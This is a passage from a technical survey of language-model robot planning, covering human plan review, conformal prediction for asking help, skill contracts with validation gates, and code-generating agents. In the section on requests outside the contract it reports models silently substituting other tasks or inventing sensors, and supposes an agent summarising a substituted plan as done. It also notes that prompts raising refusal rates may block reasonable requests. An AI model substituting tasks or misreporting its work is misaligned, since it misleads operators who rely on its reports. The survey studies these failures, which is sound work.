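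With GPT-4o's plans and no other help, participants correctly judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans, where guessing would give 1. With the classical planner they averaged 1.76, so they rejected about 12% of correct plans. Chen and colleagues do not separate missed errors from false alarms for GPT-4o. If people rejected its correct plans at the same 12% rate, they must have accepted about 36% of the wrong ones. This is a rough estimate from a small study, but the plans were short and participants knew their job was to find mistakes.

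When GPT-4o's plans came with explanations, the average rose to 1.76. But participants read in the explanation whether the plan was correct, and why, before they decided. A real system would not have that information. In another condition, participants chose a line from which GPT-4o should rewrite the plan, then judged the new version. Their average was 1.38. The drop from 1.52 could be chance, but Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have checked less carefully because they assumed the revision had fixed the plan. If so, a "revise" button could make approval less reliable.

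A larger study found strong signs of over-trust, though it tested a software assistant rather than a robot. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a repair. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written a plan for each task, and three of the plans had flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. On the flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the condition.

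Some of this trust was reasonable, because one flawed plan still led to the right result 78% of the time when it ran automatically. The clearest failure came from a request to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan hid the task's structure by putting both transactions in one step, and the assistant then skipped one of them. Without editing, this plan never produced the right result, yet 80% to 89% of participants who could not edit it trusted it.

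Letting people edit the plans helped only a little. For the currency request, it raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. It also made perfect plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. He and colleagues found that editing increased mental demand and frustration as well. Even experts can miss faults in a plan. The three who reviewed BTGenBot-2's behavior trees accepted at least five that failed.

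### Editing a tree with an assistant

A reviewer who can run a plan in simulation doesn't have to find every error by reading. In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) tested BETR-GUI, a tool that lets users simulate plans, with 60 people. Most were engineering or computer science students, or professional software developers.

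The user first defines the goal, either by placing conditions such as "green cube in bowl" or by typing it for GPT-4 to convert, and sees a picture of the result. A planner then builds a behavior tree. If the planner gets stuck, GPT-4 suggests missing preconditions. Two search methods, genetic programming and Bayesian optimization, keep improving the tree in the background. The best suggestion appears beside the user's own tree, with a score and a note on whether it reaches the goal. The user can load the suggestion, edit it or lock parts of it. The user can also run either tree in simulation one tick at a time while the nodes change color.

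Participants spent 15 minutes on each of three simulated tasks: stacking cubes, setting a table and sorting trash. They used the full tool for one task, a version without AI for another, and a version with one component missing for the third. The score depended on how close the objects ended up to their goals, with penalties for large trees, failed actions and energy use. A two-node tree that does nothing scored 0, and the best tree any participant made scored 100.

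| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full tool | 91.1 |
| Without Bayesian optimization | 90.4 |
| AI alone, after a person set the goal | 88.1 |
| Without genetic programming | 82.0 |
| Without the planner | 43.4 |
| Without the language model | 39.9 |
| Without any AI | 30.2 |

The AI tripled the average score, and the people who edited its trees added only 3 points to what it achieved alone. That difference is statistically significant, but people contributed more than those 3 points because a participant had set the starting goal for every AI-only run.

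Participants also sometimes trusted the assistant too little. One wrote, "When AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again." Even with the full tool, some people rejected a suggestion that solved the task because they thought they could do better, then found no solution themselves. The versions without the planner or the language model, whose first suggestions solved nothing, got lower usability ratings than the version with no AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

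Styrud and colleagues planted no errors, so their study measures how well people build trees with help, not how well they catch mistakes. The simulator was also unusually helpful to reviewers because it behaved identically on every run and scored each tree, so a participant could tell that a tree was bad without understanding why. A simulated run is less reliable evidence of how a tree will perform in a real kitchen, where the loaf may slip. A simulator can also reveal problems with speed and force only if it models them, and tools such as RoboCritics check the motion directly.

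### Approving rules instead of steps

A person can also approve the rules that a plan must follow and let software check the plan. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) does this for everyday planning. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts rules from the user's request. It translates each rule into temporal logic and then back into English, and the user ticks the rules that are right and sets how strict each one is with a slider. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, compares the plan with the rules and reports violations. GPT-4 can then revise the plan twice before the user has to adjust something.

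Twelve people tried the system, without a robot, on two of three scenarios: escorting relatives through a hospital, cooking for guests, and scheduling a week. Each person used the full system and three versions with parts removed. They rated the full system above plain GPT-4 for perceived quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When participants could not review the translated rules, five gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they could not correct them. Lee and colleagues did not measure how many wrong rules or plans people caught.

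Approving an English version of a rule may not be enough, because the user sees only the English, and the formula behind it can be wrong even when the English is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. This is a single benchmark, and newer models may do better.

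An example appears among the rule templates that Lee and colleagues published. The English rule is that a robot keeps cleaning until it has finished or its battery runs out. The formula is:

**G** (robotCleaning **U** (cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead))

**U** means "until", ∨ means "or", and the "not" sign reverses the meaning of the last term. As long as the battery has some charge, the condition after "until" is already true, so the robot may stop cleaning at any time. The formula requires it to clean only when the battery is dead, but anyone who reviewed the English would approve it.

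The sliders add another uncertainty because the system samples which rules to check, and a lower setting makes a rule less likely to be checked. One participant chose 70% for a rule against anyone traveling unescorted, although the scenario described the rule as part of the hospital's safety protocol. Four participants were unsure what the percentages did.

### When should the robot ask?

People can't check everything closely, so it would help if the robot asked only when it was likely to be wrong. A language model can attach a probability to each possible next step, but these probabilities are often unreliable. Options given a probability of 0.9 may be wrong much more than one time in ten. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to turn the probabilities into a rule for when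 to ask.

The model first proposes up to four next steps and gives a probability to each, and to a fifth option, "not listed here". Beforehand, people collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each. If the model gave the correct option in example *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, that example gets the score *s*ᵢ = 1 − *p*ᵢ. A high score means that the model did badly. Someone then chooses an acceptable error rate ε, and the software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

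*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q*, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are nine examples, in which the model gave the correct option these probabilities:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10

For an error rate of 20%, *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-lowest score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.35. Now it has to put the bread on "the table" in a home with two tables:

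| Option | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen table | 0.48 | Yes |
| Coffee table | 0.40 | Yes |
| Counter | 0.07 | No |
| Shelf | 0.03 | No |
| Not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which table. If the kitchen table had 0.80 and the coffee table 0.12, it would go to the kitchen table without asking. A stricter error rate makes the robot ask more often. At 10%, *k* is 9 and the threshold drops to 0.10, so the robot would ask in that case too.

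The kept options include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. With a worse model, the system keeps more options and asks for help more often. The guarantee is for an average over possible sets of examples as well as new situations, so an unlucky set can give a lower probability. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, which made the guarantee hold for 99% of such sets. Labeling the examples took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step tasks.

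In a task with several steps, each choice affects the situations that follow, so KnowNo treats the whole sequence of choices as one example. It scores the sequence by the lowest probability the model gave the correct option at any step. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the entire sequence.

In 50 trials, a physical arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With a target of 75%, KnowNo chose every step correctly in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%, compared with 38% without help. To do this, it asked a person for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so nobody could have left the robot alone for long. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, a mobile robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of step and assumes that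 the robot perceives the scene correctly and can carry the step out.

It also assumes that the person always gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people will sometimes get it wrong, although choosing between two tables is much easier than checking a full plan.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions or to extend the method to other robots:

- *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives each robot in a team its own set of options, so the user can tell which one needs help.
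- Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, fine-tune the model to leave fewer options. During training, a penalty applies when the correct option is above the threshold but a wrong one is too.
- *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) has the model list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, before it rates the robot's options. This reduced unnecessary questions.
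- *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for a VLA by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed, so physical failures count as well.

The system still needs calibration examples that resemble the robot's actual work. *INSIGHT* (2025), which studies when VLAs should request help, notes that the conformal guarantee formally holds only when the test data come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Its tests with moved or unfamiliar objects do not meet that condition. A robot calibrated in one kitchen could therefore lose its guarantee in another, and might not ask for help more often.

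### Changing the plan and stopping the robot

Some problems appear only after approval. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a robot that dropped an object and could no longer detect it got stuck in a loop. The paper's system detects such failures, asks a person to fix the problem remotely, and tells the planning model what has changed. Without that update, the robot would look for a fallen loaf on the floor even after someone had put it on the table, because the plan would still list it there.

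The person can see that the loaf has fallen, but may not see how a new step affects the rest of the errand. Showing them the new steps alongside the approved ones they replace would make the decision easier, though the robot would have to wait for an answer. Some systems don't ask at all, such as BTGenBot-2 when it replaces a failing subtree during a run.

The last option is to stop the robot. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) tested whether a robot could detect its own mistakes by watching the people around it. Twenty-eight people built a bench and packed boxes with a robot arm programmed to make errors, such as taking the wrong pipe or putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. All participants could report errors aloud, and for half of them the robot also monitored their facial movements and remarks. If these suggested surprise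 during or just after a movement, the robot paused and asked a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?"

The second version detected errors faster, and participants rated it higher as a teammate. It still needs a person who is watching, is visible to the camera, and can recognize the mistake. The robot pauses for facial movements only when more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction, which is fast enough to catch a jar placed in the wrong box but too slow to stop an arm that is about to hit someone.

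## The list of skills a plan may use, and the check that enforces it

A person reviewing the bread plan shouldn't have to know whether the robot's software calls a skill "grasp" or "pick". A computer can check the name instantly if the robot supplies an exact list of its skills.

Language models often get the names of skills, places and objects wrong. Their training data includes code for many different robots, and a model that doesn't know the right name will write a likely one. Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, tested five models on 16 errands, such as visiting every office and asking people which snack they want. They ran the generated programs in a simple simulator and sorted the errors. When a program attempted an impossible action, the error was an invented place or object 34% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% for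 StarCoder, an open model trained on code. The words "come back and tell me" caused many failures. Programs often didn't record where the robot had started, and some models made up a place to return to, such as a kitchen that the instruction never mentioned.

Putting the list in the prompt helps but isn't enough. Izzo and colleagues included the allowed actions in every prompt when they tested BTGenBot-2. GPT-5 Thinking used only those actions in 48 of 52 trees, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 47. Adding validators, which reject a bad tree and request a new one, raised Claude's count only to 48. Newer models probably use unlisted actions less often, but a robot needs a check that doesn't depend on the model.

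### What the contract contains

A skill contract is a machine-readable statement of what a plan for a particular robot may use. In Salfity and colleagues' system, it has up to three parts. The skill library lists every skill with its inputs. A second list gives the permitted control nodes, such as sequences and selectors, because a tree is useless if the robot's software can't run its nodes. The optional third part is a set of partly finished trees, called "rootstocks", that the model can fill in.

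An entry for "pick" might look like this:

```yaml
name: pick
description: Grasp an object at the robot's current location and lift it
inputs:
  object: the name of an object in the current scene
  lift_height: a number from 0.05 to 0.30 (meters)
precondition: the gripper is empty and the robot is at the object's location
returns: RUNNING, then SUCCESS or FAILURE
```

The server in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* checks each call in three ways before any motion planning. The first check confirms that all required inputs are present and have the right type, so a "pick" with no object fails. The second compares numbers with their limits, which would rule out a lift of two meters. The third looks up the named object in the current scene, so "pick baguette" fails if the camera has found only a loaf. An accepted call runs motion code that engineers wrote in advance. For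 "pick", the software generates possible grasps, discards those the arm can't reach, and checks the whole motion for collisions before the arm moves in, closes the gripper and lifts.

These checks work no matter how persuasively the model words its request. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) uses the same approach for laboratory instruments and describes the result as "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". The distinction matters for robots too, because a 20-centimeter lift is within the limits above but may still push the loaf into the next shelf if nothing checks the motion.

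### One request, from instruction to motion

Salfity and colleagues put the contract on the robot's server. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools. They worded the bread errand as "Search pantry, then fridge for bread. If found, place it on table_tabletop."

1. The operator types the instruction without needing to know the names of the skills.
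2. A coding agent queries the robot's server and receives the contract.
3. The agent writes a behavior tree in XML, using the skills and control nodes in the contract.
4. The validation gate on the robot checks the tree's format and compares it with the contract. Suppose the agent wrote "grasp" instead of "pick". The gate rejects the tree, much as a compiler rejects a program that calls an undefined function, and returns an error.
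5. The agent corrects the tree and submits it again. In the experiments, it had five retries.
6. Once a tree passes, the robot's runtime software starts it. The agent can't start it directly.

In many earlier systems, whoever wrote the prompt had to know the robot's skills and keep the list up to date. Here, an engineer who adds a skill updates the contract, and the agent finds the new skill with its next query. A manufacturer can also keep the code behind the skills private.

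Error messages that diagnose the failure seem worth writing. Hübel and colleagues tested this in a text simulation of 161 tasks. With a model of nine billion parameters, their agent succeeded 58% of the time when a failed skill returned a diagnosis, and 53% when it returned only the skill's name and status. The format of the request mattered more, as success fell to 44% when the model wrote its choices as text commands instead of structured calls with named inputs.

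Software can also prevent invalid trees by restricting the model's output during generation. Sathi and Tiwari (2026) tried this in *ORDER* with small models that wrote trees for a simulated arm. Enforcing the grammar at every step made the trees worse, but forcing only the opening of the XML could help. So it may be better to let the model write freely and check the result, at least when small models write whole trees.

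### What the experiment found

Salfity and colleagues tested 110 tasks in PyRoboSim, a robot simulator. Sixty were core tasks, and 50 varied the wording of the instructions. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Gemma 4, a smaller open model with 31 billion parameters, and ran each task with and without templates. A run failed if the agent never produced a valid tree, if the tree failed while running, or if the tree finished without reaching the goal.

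| Model and tasks | Templates | Valid on first attempt | Never valid | Failed while running | Missed the goal | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, core (60) | No | 59 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 56 (93%) |
| Sonnet, core (60) | Yes | 60 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 58 (97%) |
| Sonnet, reworded (50) | No | 49 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 45 (90%) |
| Sonnet, reworded (50) | Yes | 50 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 48 (96%) |
| Gemma, core (60) | No | 51 | 5 | 22 | 3 | 30 (50%) |
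| Gemma, core (60) | Yes | 54 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 50 (83%) |
| Gemma, reworded (50) | No | 46 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 25 (50%) |
| Gemma, reworded (50) | Yes | 45 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 41 (82%) |

The contract did its main job, since even Gemma's first tree was valid at least 85% of the time. But valid trees could still fail, and the gate had accepted the tree in 73 of the 87 failed runs in the table. The clearest case is Gemma without templates on the core tasks, where 55 of 60 trees eventually passed the gate but only 30 carried out the instruction.

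On retry, Sonnet repaired both of its invalid first trees, but Gemma repaired only 10 of the 24 it produced across the four conditions. With templates, Gemma repaired none of its six invalid first trees on the core tasks. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the extra material may sometimes overwhelm the smaller model. In a more extreme case, Sathi and Tiwari gave a fine-tuned small model a long structured description of its domain, and it produced prose instead of XML.

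### Why templates helped the smaller model

The core tasks came in five types, with 12 tasks each. In two types, the instruction gives the object's location, for example "Pick bread from pantry and place it on table_tabletop." In the other three, the robot must search one place and then another. Without templates, Gemma solved 21 of the 24 tasks with a known location but only 9 of the 36 searches. With templates, it solved 23 and 27. The searches account for 18 of the 20 extra successes.

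A search needs a selector, the control node that tries its second branch only if the first one fails. The skill library tells the model that the robot can navigate, detect and pick, but not how to arrange those skills so that an empty pantry sends the robot to the fridge. A template for this might look like the following, with the blanks in brackets:

```
Selector
├─ Sequence
│  ├─ navigate [first place]
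│  ├─ detect [object]
│  └─ pick [object]
└─ Sequence
   ├─ navigate [second place]
   ├─ detect [object]
   └─ pick [object]
```

With the templates, Gemma only has to fill in "pantry", "fridge" and "bread" and work out what comes next. It still had difficulty adding that next step. On searches that ended with placing the object somewhere, Gemma improved from 0 successes to 7 out of 12. Sonnet could usually build a selector by itself, so it had little need for the templates.

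The pouring robot in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* showed a similar effect on real hardware. It completed 29 of 40 trials when it followed a fixed sequence of pick, move, pour and place, but only 19 when the same language model chose the sequence, with the same checks on every call. In both systems, people supplied the order of the steps in advance, and checks on individual calls couldn't replace a predetermined order.

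Templates are less general than they appear from the headline figures, because somebody has to foresee what kind of task people will ask for. A template for searching two rooms won't help with folding laundry. Salfity and colleagues' tests on a physical robot support this. They used a Husarion Panther, a wheeled robot with no arm, for 14 tasks such as driving to a vending machine, stopping if a person appears and then resuming. Without templates, Sonnet and Gemma wrote a valid tree on the first attempt every time. Sonnet succeeded on all 14 tasks and Gemma scored 13.5. With templates, three first attempts were invalid, though all were repaired on the next try, and on the four most complex missions Sonnet scored only 2.5 and Gemma 3. Salfity and colleagues think these templates suited the Panther's skills less well. Each combination ran only once per task, so some of the difference could be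 chance.

People gave the half points after watching the robot and judging whether it had done what the instruction said. In one case, the instruction was to pan back and forth, but the tree made the robot spin continuously, which can happen even when every node in the tree is valid.

Some of the simulation goals were also ambiguous. One instruction told the robot to search the pantry and then the desk for snacks, and continued, "If found, pick it up and return to dining." To pass, the robot had to end up in the dining room even if there were no snacks. A tree that stopped at the desk after finding none would fail, though many people would read the instruction as telling the robot to stop there.

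### Checking preconditions as well as names

Most failures in simulation happened while the tree was running. Salfity and colleagues attribute these mainly to faulty logic, such as trying to pick up an object when the gripper already holds one. Hu and colleagues found the same mistake in 2023. A gate that checks only names and inputs can't catch it, because "pick" is a real skill, the object exists, and the problem depends on what the robot did earlier.

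Hübel and colleagues rate Salfity and colleagues' contract as only partial because, in their view, a full contract also declares each skill's preconditions and what its results mean. Their own system checks the preconditions before each physical skill starts. On a real four-legged robot, the model tried to press something without first looking around. The software blocked the action, and the model surveyed the area and tried again. With a simulated battery reserve of 9%, the software blocked the robot from driving, and the model reported the problem and ended the task without completing it. *ADM-Planner* (2026) also validates the whole plan first, then rechecks each action against the robot's latest record of the scene.

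Checking at the last moment uses the most recent information, but a failed check may leave the robot halfway through the errand, with the fridge open and a loaf in its gripper. A verifier like SafeGate's, which steps through the whole plan before the robot moves, could reject a second "pick". It can't predict whether the loaf will slip, so the later check is still necessary.

### Requests outside the contract

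Salfity and colleagues also gave the models ten requests that the robot had no skills for. On the simulated robot, Sonnet refused seven and Gemma refused five. On the Panther, both refused seven.

In most of the other cases, the agent wrote a valid tree for a similar task that the robot could do. When told to call the elevator, for example, it combined moving and waiting. When told to ask a person their name, the agent dropped its role and replied in the chat. Only one tree, which Gemma wrote for the simulated robot, referred to things that didn't exist in the robot's world, including a TV. The gate is designed to catch that error, but it accepts a tree that moves and waits instead of calling the elevator, because it compares the tree only with the contract, not with the instruction.

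Salfity and colleagues suspect that the Panther's shorter list of skills left the models less to improvise with. If so, giving a robot more skills could make a model less likely to refuse requests that need a skill the robot lacks. The evidence is thin, since only Gemma's refusals differed between the robots, and only by two requests.

A larger benchmark suggests that the habit is widespread. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models a photograph and an instruction that they should not have carried out as stated. In 1,067 cases, the instruction required a sense or ability that the robot lacked, such as smelling whether an orange had gone bad. Sonnet 4.6 declined 17.9% of these and GPT-5.4 declined 8.5%. GPT-5.4's workarounds included squeezing an object to check whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch, and carrying an item to an "odor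 sensor area" that the model had made up. More reasoning didn't help overall. Across all instruction types in the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Mini declined 14.2% with reasoning off and 9.8% at the highest setting.

Sonnet refused far more often in Salfity and colleagues' tests. An explicit list may make a missing skill easier to notice, but the requests and prompts were too different between tests to attribute the difference in refusals to the contract.

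When Yeke and colleagues added to the prompt that declining was a valid response and listed when to do it, the overall rate of declining rose from 15% to 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini and from 18% to 91% for Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. This change is easy to make and worth trying on any robot. However, every instruction in the benchmark called for declining, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The figures don't show how many reasonable requests the new prompt would block.

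Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, handles this trade-off by giving each mistake a cost. Software estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then chooses to execute, ask or refuse. Suppose the only doubt is whether the robot can do the task, and let *p* be the probability that the instruction is clear and feasible. With Derner's default costs, the expected costs are:

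- execute: 3(1 − *p*), because trying an infeasible task costs 3
- ask: 1, whether or not the question was necessary
- refuse: 4*p*, because refusing a good instruction costs 4

The robot takes the option with the lowest expected penalty. It executes if *p* is above 2/3, refuses if *p* is below 1/4, and otherwise asks. An operator who finds questions more annoying can raise the penalty for asking, which moves both thresholds without retraining.

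Derner tested this on written instructions with three small models. On household tasks, the average cost per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods, including a prompt that told the model the costs. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. In two new settings, a production cell and a mobile robot, its cost was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons, though never significantly higher. Each decision took eleven model outputs instead of one.

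Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. A robot that waits by the elevator could be useful if someone nearby can press the button, as long as the operator knows that the robot won't press it. With a readable plan, an operator who asked for an elevator would see that no step in the tree calls one. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the agent could first summarize the tree in ordinary language. But an agent that has substituted one task for another might write "calls the elevator" in its summary, so the operator should see the steps as well.

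## How models write the low-level program

Engineers wrote the code for every skill that Salfity and colleagues' robot used. In other systems, a language model writes the code for a step such as "Pick up the bread", sometimes less than a minute before the robot runs it.

### From a plan step to a program

The model usually receives some or all of the following:

- the step to carry out
- a list of functions it may call, with the inputs, outputs and a short description of each
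- examples of how to call them
- observations, such as a camera image, a description of the scene, or the error messages from its last program

It returns a program, usually in Python, and ordinary software runs it. The length of the program depends mostly on the functions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested models with functions at two levels of detail. With the high-level ones, a program for picking up the bread can be this short:

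```python
position, rotation = sample_grasp_pose("bread")
open_gripper()
goto_pose(position, rotation, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
```

The first function, `sample_grasp_pose`, does most of the work. An engineer wrote it to find the named object in the camera image and choose a way to hold it. Without it, the model has to spell out those steps:

```python
import numpy as np

view = get_observation()["robot0_robotview"]
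color = view["images"]["rgb"]
depth = view["images"]["depth"]

# Segmentation: which pixels are bread?
found = segment_sam3_text_prompt(color, "loaf of bread")
loaf = max(found, key=lambda item: item["score"])["mask"]

# Grasp planning: how could the gripper hold it?
options, scores = plan_grasp(depth, view["intrinsics"], loaf.astype(int))
grasp = view["pose_mat"] @ options[scores.argmax()]
position, rotation = grasp[:3, 3], to_quaternion(grasp[:3, :3])

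# Inverse kinematics: which joint angles put the gripper there?
up = np.array([0, 0, 0.1])
open_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position + up, rotation))
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position, rotation))
close_gripper()
move_to_joints(solve_ik(position + 2 * up, rotation))
```

The segmentation function and the grasp planner both run neural networks. The planner proposes gripper poses and scores each one. These poses are relative to the camera, so the program uses the `@` operator to multiply the best one by the camera's pose and get a pose in the room. The function `to_quaternion`, which changes the format of a rotation, isn't on the list, so the model would have to write that as well.

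This program would often work, but it doesn't handle some ordinary problems. If the segmentation finds no bread, `max` receives an empty list and the program crashes. If the gripper closes beside the loaf, the arm lifts nothing and the program still ends normally. The program also doesn't check whether the arm will hit a jar on the way.

### What happens when the helpful functions go away

Earlier systems, including Code as Policies, relied on high-level functions, so it was hard to tell how much of their success came from the model rather than the engineers. Fu and colleagues separated the two by testing 12 models on seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, rearranging a stack, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing an object from one arm to the other. They ran 100 trials per task in each of several tiers. In the S tiers, the model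 writes a single program. In the M tiers, it can write another after seeing what happened, but nobody resets the scene.

| Tier | Functions | Object positions | Feedback after each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact, from the simulator | None |
| S2 | High-level | From the camera | None |
| S3 | Low-level, with examples | From the camera | None |
| S4 | Low-level, no examples | From the camera | None |
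| M1 | High-level | From the camera | Printed text and error messages |
| M2 | High-level | From the camera | Text and errors, plus camera images |
| M3 | High-level | From the camera | Text and errors, plus a written description of what changed |
| M4 | Low-level, with examples | From the camera | Text and errors, plus a written description of what changed |

For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote programs with the same functions, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time on average. The best models in S4 succeeded a little over 30% of the time. The comparison favors the researchers, because they could run and fix their programs for as long as they liked, while a model in S4 had one try and couldn't test anything. The simple cube tasks took the researchers less than a day, but inserting the peg and passing an object between arms took two to three weeks each.

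Average success rose at every step from S4 up to S1. Programs crashed more often with low-level functions, but Fu and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference. Adding examples of how to call each function helped almost every model.

High-level functions also have a drawback, because they fix choices that a program might need to make differently. Using low-level functions, one program for the spill first used a vision model to point at it and, if that failed, searched for a "stain" and then for "brown liquid". Another program rejected grasps from the side, even high-scoring ones, because reaching down from above is usually safer on an open table. The same rule would be a mistake for bread on a fridge shelf, where the shelf above blocks the gripper from reaching down.

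In the M tiers, printed text and error messages (M1) helped most models, and successful programs often printed extra information, such as the height of a cube, to show whether a step had worked. But adding camera images (M2) made results worse than text alone. Fu and colleagues suspect this is because training data rarely pairs code with pictures of its physical effects. This may have changed, since some newer models can steer a robot directly from camera images.

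The best results came when a separate vision-language model described the scene and, after each program, what had changed (M3). For the bread, it might write that the arm is raised but the loaf is still on the shelf. Gemini 3 Pro did better with low-level functions and these descriptions (M4) than with high-level functions and a single try (S2). Feedback can therefore partly make up for the lack of high-level functions. Fu and colleagues used only Gemini 3 Pro to write the descriptions, so descriptions from a weaker model might help less.

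### CaP-Agent0

Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, an agent that uses the low-level functions and needs no extra training. It combines the written descriptions with a small library of reusable code and several candidate programs per turn.

The library came from the models' own work. Fu and colleagues collected the successful S3 programs from all 12 models and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out helper functions that kept recurring and weren't tied to one task. Nine made it into the library. Most handle geometry, such as finding the 3D position of a pixel. If a pixel is in column *u* and row *v*, and the camera measures a depth *z* there, its position relative to the camera is:

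*x* = (*u* − *c*ₓ) *z* / *f*ₓ and *y* = (*v* − *c*ᵧ) *z* / *f*ᵧ

Here *c*ₓ and *c*ᵧ are the coordinates of the image's center, and *f*ₓ and *f*ᵧ are the camera's focal lengths in pixels. If the focal length is 600 and the loaf appears 150 pixels to the right of center at a depth of 0.8 meters, it is 150 × 0.8 / 600 = 0.2 meters to the right of the camera's axis. Another of the nine functions keeps only grasps that point within about 37 degrees of straight down.

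At each turn, the agent collects nine candidate programs, either all from one model or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model call merges them into one. This seems to help mainly because some candidates already include code to handle possible failures. In one run without the extra candidates, the grasp planner returned a position close to the robot's base, far from the cube, and the program moved the robot there anyway. The next version checked only for that mistake. Merged programs more often had a fallback from the start.

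CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the researchers' programs on four of the seven tasks. With three models supplying candidates, it succeeded in 97% to 100% of trials at lifting a cube, stacking cubes and wiping the spill. It succeeded in only 20% at passing an object between arms and never inserted the peg, so its average was 68%. Fu and colleagues also prompted it to act as a debugger and trust nothing without evidence, but its average fell to 65%.

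An agent that could react to what happened sometimes did better than a program that people had spent weeks debugging. In a household simulator, a robot had to find a radio and pick it up. The researchers' fixed program succeeded in 36% of 25 trials, often failing because the robot drove so close that it lost sight of the radio. CaP-Agent0 backed the robot up for a better view and succeeded in 56%. On a physical robot, a person could also type comments between programs. After the person typed "grasped the apple too high", the agent changed its code and picked up the apple.

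### Training a small model on the results

A smaller model can also learn from running its programs. In an experiment called CaP-RL, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with seven billion parameters, on three of the tasks. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write a group of programs for the same task and compares their rewards. If program *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is:

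*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight programs succeed and earn 1, and the others earn 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. Training then makes the successful programs more likely and the failed ones less likely. Fu and colleagues used exact object positions (S1) during training so that a good program wouldn't fail because of a bad camera reading, then tested the model with real or simulated cameras.

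| | Before training | After training | Researchers' program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real arm | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real arm | 12% | 76% | 84% |

One program the model wrote before the training located both cubes, moved the gripper above the green one and opened the gripper, but never picked up the red one. After the training, the model wrote the full sequence. It also calculated how high to hold the red cube from the measured heights of both cubes, whereas the earlier program had just added 5 centimeters.

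The real-arm figures come from 25 trials each, so the gap between the trained model and the researchers could be due to chance. The model was also trained on the same tasks it was tested on. It handled a few variations, such as putting a tennis ball on a cube, but Fu and colleagues give no success rate for them. The results don't show that it could do less similar tasks, such as picking up a loaf of bread.

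### Writing in pieces and adding probes

Multi-turn feedback is most useful when the program prints the right information. In *ModuLoop*, Yoon, Lee and Sim (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, write code for hand-eye calibration, which works out where the camera is relative to the arm. Without this calibration, a robot can see an object but can't tell where to reach for it. The program had to move a real arm through a series of positions, locate a marker on the arm with a depth camera and compute the conversion between camera and arm coordinates. A run counted as accurate if the error was below 2 centimeters.

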